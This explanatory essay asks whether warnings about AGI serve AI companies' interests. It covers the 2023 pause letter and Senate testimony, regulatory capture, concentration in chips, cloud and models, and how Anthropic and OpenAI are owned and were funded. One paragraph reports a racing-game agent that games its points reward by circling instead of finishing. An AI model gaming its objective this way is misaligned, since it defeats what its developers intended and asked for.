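# AGI Fears, Corporate Power and Which AI Risks Get Attention

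## What does each side of the dispute claim?

Since 2023, researchers, investors, politicians and AI companies have argued about whether warnings of dangerous artificial intelligence protect the public or the companies that issue them. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction, yet their companies have raised or spent record sums to make AI more capable. Some observers conclude that the executives don't believe what they say, and that a frightening product looks impressive to investors. Others think the executives do believe it, but expect somebody to build the technology anyway and would rather build it themselves.

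Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as "frontier AI". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers mass death or damage on a very large scale, including extinction. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance, lost work and harm to users' mental health.

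### Five claims

The charge that "AI doom is a corporate ploy" bundles together several claims that need different evidence:

1. A few companies and their investors dominate frontier AI.
2. Fear of AGI helped them to reach that position.
3. Safety measures entrench the leaders, because smaller rivals can't afford to comply.
4. Corporate incentives decide which risks researchers study and governments regulate.
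5. Financial interest distorts what people say in public about AI's power and danger.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Perhaps a few companies dominate because chips and data centres cost so much, and fear of AGI had little to do with it. A licensing law might shut out start-ups even if everyone who drafted it meant well. A company may profit both from exaggerating what its product can do and from denying that the product is dangerous.

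None of the five claims settles whether AI is dangerous. They could all be true even if AGI goes on to kill everyone, or all be false even if AGI is never built.

### How the dispute took shape in 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It warned of risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", and said that decisions about them "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". More than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

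On its face, the letter made a demand of the leading companies, but one signatory, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The Musk Foundation was also a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, told Reuters that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI".

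Mitchell had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the social costs of large language models, with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four replied to the letter on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), the research organisation that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including tools to tell synthetic media from real, and with its point about unelected tech leaders. They objected to the rest as "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do, shifts responsibility from the builders to the systems themselves, and ignores the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to take responsibility for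 their products' output.

In this reply, the four authors mainly blamed the extinction story on longtermism, the philosophical view that the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now, which they called a dangerous ideology. They blamed the profit motive for the race to build larger models, but they did not accuse AI companies of inventing the extinction story to sell software. The suspicion that the companies gain from the fear grew stronger in May, when the companies joined in voicing it.

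On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He asked for a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could take licences away. He also asked for independent audits and for safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself out into the world. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush record of the hearing, also records Altman asking the senators several times to spare start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. He told them "the regulatory pressure should be on us", and on Google and the few others in the lead.

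Others at the same hearing raised these objections. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also favoured licences, warned of rules so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether corporate concentration worried him. Altman replied that only a relatively small number of providers would be able to make the most advanced models, which had dangers but also benefits, because there would be fewer companies to monitor closely. Of everything he told the senators, this comes closest to the safety argument for having few competitors that his critics suspect him of making. But he didn't ask Congress to limit the number of competitors, and in the same answer he said he wanted consumers to have a choice.

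Altman also rejected the pause letter. He thought its framing was wrong and preferred audits and safety standards to a "calendar clock pause", although he added that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Critics who treat the letter and the testimony as one campaign have to explain why the field's most prominent company head opposed the letter's main demand.

Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. People who worked well outside AI also signed, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. The Center for AI Safety's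 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. It also said that addressing the harms people already suffer from AI was crucial, but the widely quoted statement doesn't mention them. The same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture means steering rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then a Meta executive, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" in a post quoted in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. LeCun thought the real danger was that a few companies would use fear to set the rules and then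 control a technology on which everyone depends.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency. He recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that he joined the government in 1976 expecting to teach regulators that their rules cost too much. He was surprised to find that many regulators already understood the economics, and that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules. Some industry people feared he would get rid of the rules. He concluded that firms often want protection from competition and technological change, and that a well-designed regulation can provide it while the public believes the regulation serves only the public. In his earliest example, thirteenth-century London weavers secured a provision in Magna Carta that all cloth must match the dimensions of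 theirs.

The theory takes its name from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors one day a week. Regulators were content because the rule was easy to administer. The Baptists were sincere, and the bootleggers' profits were not evidence that drink was harmless. If anything, the theory depends on a real problem, since Yandle thought such alliances succeed best when the self-interested party can appeal to "an overarching public concern."

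So evidence that a company stands to gain from an AI licensing law identifies that company as a bootlegger, but it doesn't show that the law's other supporters are insincere or that the danger is imaginary. Likewise, Hinton's sincerity is not evidence that the law won't give OpenAI control of the market.

Two critics of licensing illustrate the difference in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, a commentary from late 2023. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, thought that sincere believers in AI doom might be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms" by pushing for rules that only large companies can afford. This closely matches Yandle's theory, and the believers' sincerity doesn't refute it. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, went further, saying that large companies were themselves "creating fear of AI leading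 to human extinction" to avoid competing with open source. The companies may well have amplified the fear, but the dates show that they didn't create it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) traces the worry to a warning by Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded, and finds the underlying idea of machines that design ever better machines in a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good.

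The moral argument in such an alliance can also change while the interest stays the same. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper that applies Yandle's theory to several US administrations, finds the pattern in all of them but notes that which kind of Baptist argument wins depends on who governs. Altman's testimony changed in a way that fits this finding. When he returned to the Senate in 2025, under a president hostile to AI regulation, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported, and presented it as a condition of continued American success. A critic can read the change as proof that his talk of licences in 2023 was tactical. But the change fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI wanted licences to keep out rivals, because the company would then have had reason to keep asking for them.

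### Who holds which position

Press coverage usually presents two camps, one worried about present harms and the other about extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe both stereotypes and challenge them. They trace the disagreement partly to a factual question, how likely people are to build autonomous systems they can't control. Much of the quarrel over money, urgency and good faith comes from the camps' different answers to that question. They also find that both camps mostly doubt that technology companies will take responsibility seriously, and that they support many of the same policies.

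It helps to sort people in the dispute over corporate power by whether they think AGI could be catastrophic and whether they want governments to constrain AI companies.

Gebru and Bender answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that treats the power of technology companies as the central problem of AI policy, roughly agrees. All three consider talk of extinction a distraction from harms that people suffer now, though whether it does distract is an empirical question. They want much more regulation of what companies already do.

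LeCun and Ng answer no and mostly no. David Sacks, a venture investor who became the Trump administration's AI adviser in 2025, is also in this camp, as are many of his fellow investors. They borrow the critics' language about hype and capture but draw the opposite conclusion, that governments should leave developers alone and let open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, keep the market competitive. They have interests of their own. Meta was giving its models away when LeCun made this case, and investors in AI start-ups would bear some of the cost of any licensing regime.

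Other people answer yes to both questions, and the claim that AGI fears are a corporate ploy does not explain their views well. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He distrusts the companies because he thinks the danger is real. The Future of Life Institute takes a similar view. In 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it. It is hard to see how OpenAI would profit from a ban on the technology it is trying to build, although an incumbent can profit from a licence that its rivals can't afford.

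The companies disagree with one another. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, but Meta did not. At the 2023 hearing, IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and not the underlying technology, which suits a company that sells AI to other businesses. By 2026 the head of Anthropic was leading calls for frontier developers to slow down together under outside checks, and his critics responded with the same suspicions as in 2023.

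### Where a claim comes from, and whether it is true

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. Even if Altman warns of extinction because it helps him raise money, whether AI could cause extinction depends on how the systems work and what people do with them.

But most people can't check the technical arguments, so they rely on testimony, and then the speaker's interest does matter. How much weight a warning deserves depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener starts out giving some danger a 10% chance. A warning from a witness who would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it weren't should raise that estimate to 25%. A company might give the same warning 90% of the time if the danger were real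 and 80% of the time if it weren't, because alarm attracts investors. Its warning should raise the estimate only to about 11%. If the company would be equally likely to warn either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. The listener shouldn't go below 10% merely because the company has something to gain. That would make sense only if the company were more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real than when it was.

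The same caution applies to reassuring claims. Brookings argued in 2025 that AI firms were not very close to building systems that could threaten humanity and that policymakers should address more urgent harms first. It disclosed that Meta gives it unrestricted funding and said this did not influence the findings. A reader may reasonably trust the conclusion a little less because of the funding, but dismissing the arguments for that reason would repeat the mistake of dismissing the extinction statement because Altman signed it.

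Some evidence can be checked without trusting the people who present it. The same commentary describes a software agent whose developers trained it to collect points in a racing game, expecting it to win the race. Instead, it went round in circles collecting points and never finished. Anyone with the game and the training code can reproduce that result. How much a toy case shows about far more capable systems is debatable, but the answer doesn't depend on the motives of the people who cite it.

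## How concentrated is frontier AI, and who owns it?

The claim that a few companies and their investors dominate frontier AI is the easiest of the five to check, because companies file accounts and researchers count chips. The answer depends on the stage of the industry, since a few firms could dominate one stage and face stiff competition at another. Some firms design chips and others manufacture them. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent them out, developers train models on them, and someone then has to get the models to customers.

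### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares of a market. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise to 3,400. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US authorities consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated, and presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points.

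The hard part of measuring concentration is deciding what counts as the market. The usual test is whether a single firm that controlled every product in the proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the proposed market is too narrow. A business that wants its emails summarised could switch from a frontier model to a free one, but a business that needs the best available coding model couldn't, so the two uses may belong to different markets. Many customers also pay for several models at once. Google installs many of the chips it designs in its own data centres, and counting those chips as part of the chip market would make other chipmakers' shares much smaller.

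### Chip design and manufacture

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, but estimates of its share range from about 90% to about a third. The highest estimate comes from 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the computing power the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google 25.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. The lowest is a forecast by research firm DIGITIMES, covered in Taiwan by 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, that Nvidia will make 33.1% of the accelerators shipped in 2027.

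DIGITIMES counts chips, so a chip counts as much as one several times as powerful. The 90% figure is probably a share of sales, which leaves out the chips Google keeps for itself. But the market is highly concentrated by all of these estimates. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and Google alone give a Herfindahl index above 4,500. DIGITIMES expects 26 million accelerators to ship in 2027, including more than 8 million from Google and more than 3 million from Amazon. Together with Nvidia's one-third share, those figures give an index of about 2,200.

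Prices are a more direct sign of market power. Nvidia charges about $30,000 for a top accelerator and has a profit margin of about 75%, roughly 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's, according to 虎嗅网. Nvidia would struggle to keep that margin if its customers had good alternatives.

Nvidia's customers are looking for alternatives. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*, Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan put Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025. He also cited one developer that now needs three days to get a model running on AMD's chips, down from six to twelve months a year earlier, because newer AI models do much of the engineering. If that is typical, Nvidia's software no longer protects it as well by making it hard for customers to switch. In China, where US export controls restrict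 Nvidia's sales, its share of the AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

Competition among chip designers does little to ease the bottleneck in manufacturing, because customers who turn from Nvidia to AMD or Google usually wait for the same factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals, as Hindustan Times notes. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC at about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

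### Cloud computing

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google held the most in that count, largely because of its own chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, but that understates what they can use, because some rent capacity abroad or obtain smuggled chips. DIGITIMES estimates that these indirect routes and direct sales together accounted for 15–25% of Nvidia's data-centre business.

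OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI found that OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers, including those inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half. So a newcomer with enough money could in principle have rented a lot of capacity at that time, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's use was growing faster than the world supply.

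### Models and the routes to customers

Nobody publishes official market shares for AI models. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl index of about 2,770. Menlo is not a neutral source, since it had built up a stake in Anthropic worth more than $14 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Its estimate also leaves out consumers, among whom OpenAI was much stronger. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Altman.

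Developers reach many of their business customers through the cloud companies' marketplaces. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that these sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The cloud company bills the customer and keeps a fee, which Reuters calculated at about 16 cents per dollar for 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The cloud company also sees Anthropic's prices and commercial terms while selling its own models to the same customers.

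The largest companies can also add AI to products that people already have. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute complained that cloud companies were automatically upgrading business customers to new AI features and raising the price. A start-up with an equally good model would have to win those customers one at a time.

### Why costs favour size

In 2023 the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could, as with water pipes. Training is a large fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $1 billion to train and $20 a year per user to run. To cover its costs in the first year, a developer with 100 million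 users would need $30 from each. A rival with an equally good model but only 10 million users would need $120, so it would have to charge four times as much or lose money. The same model can also write code, translate and answer customers' questions, so a developer can spread the training cost over many lines of business.

Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern fairly well. In 2024 it spent $2.52 billion on computing and infrastructure and had revenue of $386 million. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion and had revenue of $4.58 billion. In the first nine months of 2026 its revenue reached $33.24 billion and its operating loss shrank to $1.26 billion, according to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO*. The computing figures include the cost of serving customers, so they aren't purely fixed costs. Still, revenue grew much faster than computing costs, as one would expect if size helps. Anthropic made an operating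 profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. That profit undercuts the AI Now Institute's judgement in 2025 that no profitable use of the technology was on the horizon.

Size also helps companies secure scarce inputs. One DIGITIMES analyst thinks Google is ahead of other cloud companies in custom chips because its orders are large enough to reserve Taiwanese manufacturing capacity, whereas Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have run into design or supply problems. Few researchers have trained a frontier model, and rich companies can outbid poorer ones for them. Developers with many users can learn from what those users ask and correct, although it is unclear how much of an advantage this gives.

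Two features of the business work against natural monopoly. Running a model costs far more than copying ordinary software, because every answer uses computing power. Models also go out of date quickly, so the leader has to pay the fixed cost again for each generation, which gives a well-funded rival a new chance to overtake it. Vipra and Korinek themselves expected quite intense competition among models behind the frontier. They worried most that a firm with the best model would extend its dominance into the businesses that depend on that model.

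### Who owns and controls Anthropic and OpenAI

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to trade on a stock exchange in its own right. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The Korea Times reported in *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* that the company sold another $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. All seven make chips or memory, or rent out computing power.

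Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that after the sale Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, stakes worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the sale price. Neither company's shares carry ordinary votes, and Amazon has no board seat. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10%, worth nearly $150 billion. Other holders include venture funds and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who feared AGI long before Anthropic existed.

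Control of the company works quite differently from ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, describes two special shares, neither of which carries any right to profits:

- The founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. These include the election of three of the seven directors. Each founder who stays with the company gets one vote on how to use it.
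- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a Class T share that lets it appoint and remove the other four directors.

Anthropic says the trust helps balance profit against its public mission, which it defines as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust formally controls the board, but a vacancy can weaken that control. In early October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, and under the company's rules the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees voting together can also overrule the trust. He expects the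 founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left.

Anthropic's biggest investors can't outvote its founders, but they have another hold on the company. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its contractual obligations totaled $895.4 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. That is about 27 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If growth disappoints, the founders will still have their votes, but their suppliers' terms may determine what the company can do.

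Most of the $104 billion headline loss for those nine months is an accounting effect, so it is a poor measure of this danger. Investors held notes that convert into Anthropic shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders, and that increase counts as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

OpenAI began as a non-profit, but since a restructuring in October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). At the time of the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own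 safety thresholds. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in their position.

In both companies, people who own a minority of the shares have legal control. This is common in the industry. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. A few founders, rather than investors as a group, therefore control several of the leading companies in frontier AI.

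### Investments that return as purchases

Amazon's agreement with Anthropic shows how an investor's money can return to it as revenue. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each released when Anthropic reaches a computing capacity target, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic, in turn, has committed to spend $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic is therefore both a customer of Amazon and an investment that becomes more valuable if Anthropic's sales rise. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon reported gains of $62.9 billion on its private investments, mostly from Anthropic.

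The US Federal Trade Commission studied three such partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and its staff published a report in January 2025. The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired large equity stakes, some rights to a share of revenue, and varying rights to be consulted or to exercise control. Some agreements required the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff thought the partnerships might harm competition by leaving other developers short of computing power and engineers, making it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch to another cloud, and giving the cloud companies confidential information about firms they compete with. The report described these as areas to watch and didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

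Nearly two years later, Anthropic gave investors much the same warning. It said the cloud companies might put their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's, and might learn things from the relationship that help their own models. Lichtenberg reported that Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the commission's chair, said that week that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

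Some investors also worry that circular funding makes demand look larger than it is. By Cembalest's count, Nvidia spent 58% of its operating cash flow over three quarters on acquisitions and on stakes in other companies, some of which buy its chips. If an AI developer's only money came from Nvidia, its chip purchases would show only that Nvidia was willing to fund them. Anthropic clearly has other income. It earned $33 billion in nine months, and no single customer provided more than a tenth of it. This demand is real, but that doesn't mean it will grow enough to cover $895 billion of obligations, as Anthropic's suppliers are counting on it to do.

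### How secure is the leaders' position?

The leading model developers haven't stayed in front for long, which suggests that none of them dominates the market in the ordinary sense. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024, and a Google model took the lead that August. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models also fell, from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Even Anthropic, on its way to a record share sale, had what Mowshowitz describes as a rough patch in the third quarter of 2026, when customers disliked some of its models and OpenAI's looked impressive. The setback was mild, since Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter.

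Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A year earlier it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much. But even if the lag is a year, anyone who can wait that long will be able to run something close to today's best model without paying its developer.

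Prices have fallen very quickly for work that several firms can do. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) between November 2022 and October 2024. Better chips and methods account for part of the fall, but a monopolist would have had little reason to pass nearly all of the savings on to its customers.

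The strongest challenge from outside the United States comes from China. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released an open-weight reasoning model in January 2025 that came close to OpenAI's best. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run for the underlying model at under $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and staff, but it suggests that companies can follow the leaders for far less than the leaders spend. By late 2026, according to Cembalest's analysis, Chinese open-weight models accounted for a large share of the text that AI models process. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, is much smaller. Investors valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025, the same month that Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $183 billion.

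This shows that the leaders compete hard and that others can follow them closely, but it is weaker evidence that a newcomer can join them. The AI Now Institute observed in 2025 that Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the main players, two years after the market had seemed ready for disruption, and that OpenAI and Anthropic depended on money from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Much of the turnover since then has taken place within this group. The lead might stop changing hands if one developer built AI systems that could improve their successors well before its rivals did. On Mowshowitz's reading, this is Anthropic's core plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

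Frontier AI is currently monopolized only at a few points in chip manufacturing. Nvidia dominates chip design but is losing ground, and five companies own most of the computing capacity. Model development is an oligopoly in which a few firms compete for first place, with much more competition a few months behind them. But counting the leading models overstates the number of independent competitors. Google designs chips, owns more AI computing capacity than anyone else and trains Gemini. It also resells Claude and owns 13.4% of Anthropic, which makes Claude, so it still gets part of the money when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude.

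## Did fear of AGI help to create the leading companies?

Fear of AGI helped to create OpenAI and Anthropic, and it brought DeepMind some of its early money. Some of the founders and donors thought that nobody would be able to control AGI, while others worried about who would control it, and especially that Google might. It is much harder to show that frontier AI would be less concentrated today without these fears.

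### DeepMind's early backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. The next year Legg told an interviewer that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, backed DeepMind and later invested in Anthropic. He had doubted that AI was dangerous until March 2009, when he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that AGI could kill everyone. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn later invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups because he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care".

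Jaan Tallinn's part in DeepMind is easy to overstate. Replying to a forum post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that he had missed the first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Sam Altman gives fear of AGI a bigger role. In a February 2023 Twitter post, he said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But Altman didn't raise DeepMind's money, and he may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who thinks OpenAI's work could end the world.

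Google bought DeepMind in 2014, as Tom's Hardware notes. Google already had a large AI group, and after the purchase its advertising profits could pay for DeepMind's research. Fear of AGI explains little of this, though the purchase gave other people a reason to be afraid.

### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI's replies to it, made the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* presents them in order. The collection is incomplete, because both sides had reason to pick emails that helped them. But the founders wrote most of the emails years before the lawsuit, so they are fairly good evidence of what the founders wanted.

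On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

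Most of the fear in the emails is about rivals. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. They told Musk that the company structure he was demanding would let him become a dictator too.

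The mission also made it cheaper to hire people. In early 2016 OpenAI's standard offer was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, and one researcher who was close to accepting earned $800,000 a year at Facebook. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," Brockman wrote in January 2018. He thought keeping it meant trying to remain a non-profit and working harder on safety. He seems to have believed in the danger and also to have known that the belief was useful, since he wrote a few lines later that it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died.

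### From donations to investment

Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI says that, as a non-profit, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024).

One of the largest gifts came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, and the foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over it than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than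 the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Critics thought the grant gave OpenAI something more valuable than cash: the endorsement of people who worried about AI. Hoffman made this argument in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, and calculated that the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Moskovitz later put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates support him, since OpenAI was already 15 months old when it received the grant. He thinks that without it, OpenAI would have turned to investors sooner.

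OpenAI was going to need many more chips anyway. In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why universities could no longer keep up. A large cluster of chips had once let Google run more experiments than a university, but not bigger ones. Now researchers could join hundreds of chips for a single experiment, and the smallest cluster that could compete had grown 10 to 100 times. In July he estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 of these chips and Facebook's had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

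By then Musk himself doubted that a non-profit was still the right structure, according to a message from Brockman that month. Musk left the board in February 2018, after the founders failed to agree on who would control a for-profit company. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company without him, controlled by the non-profit and with a limit on what investors could earn.

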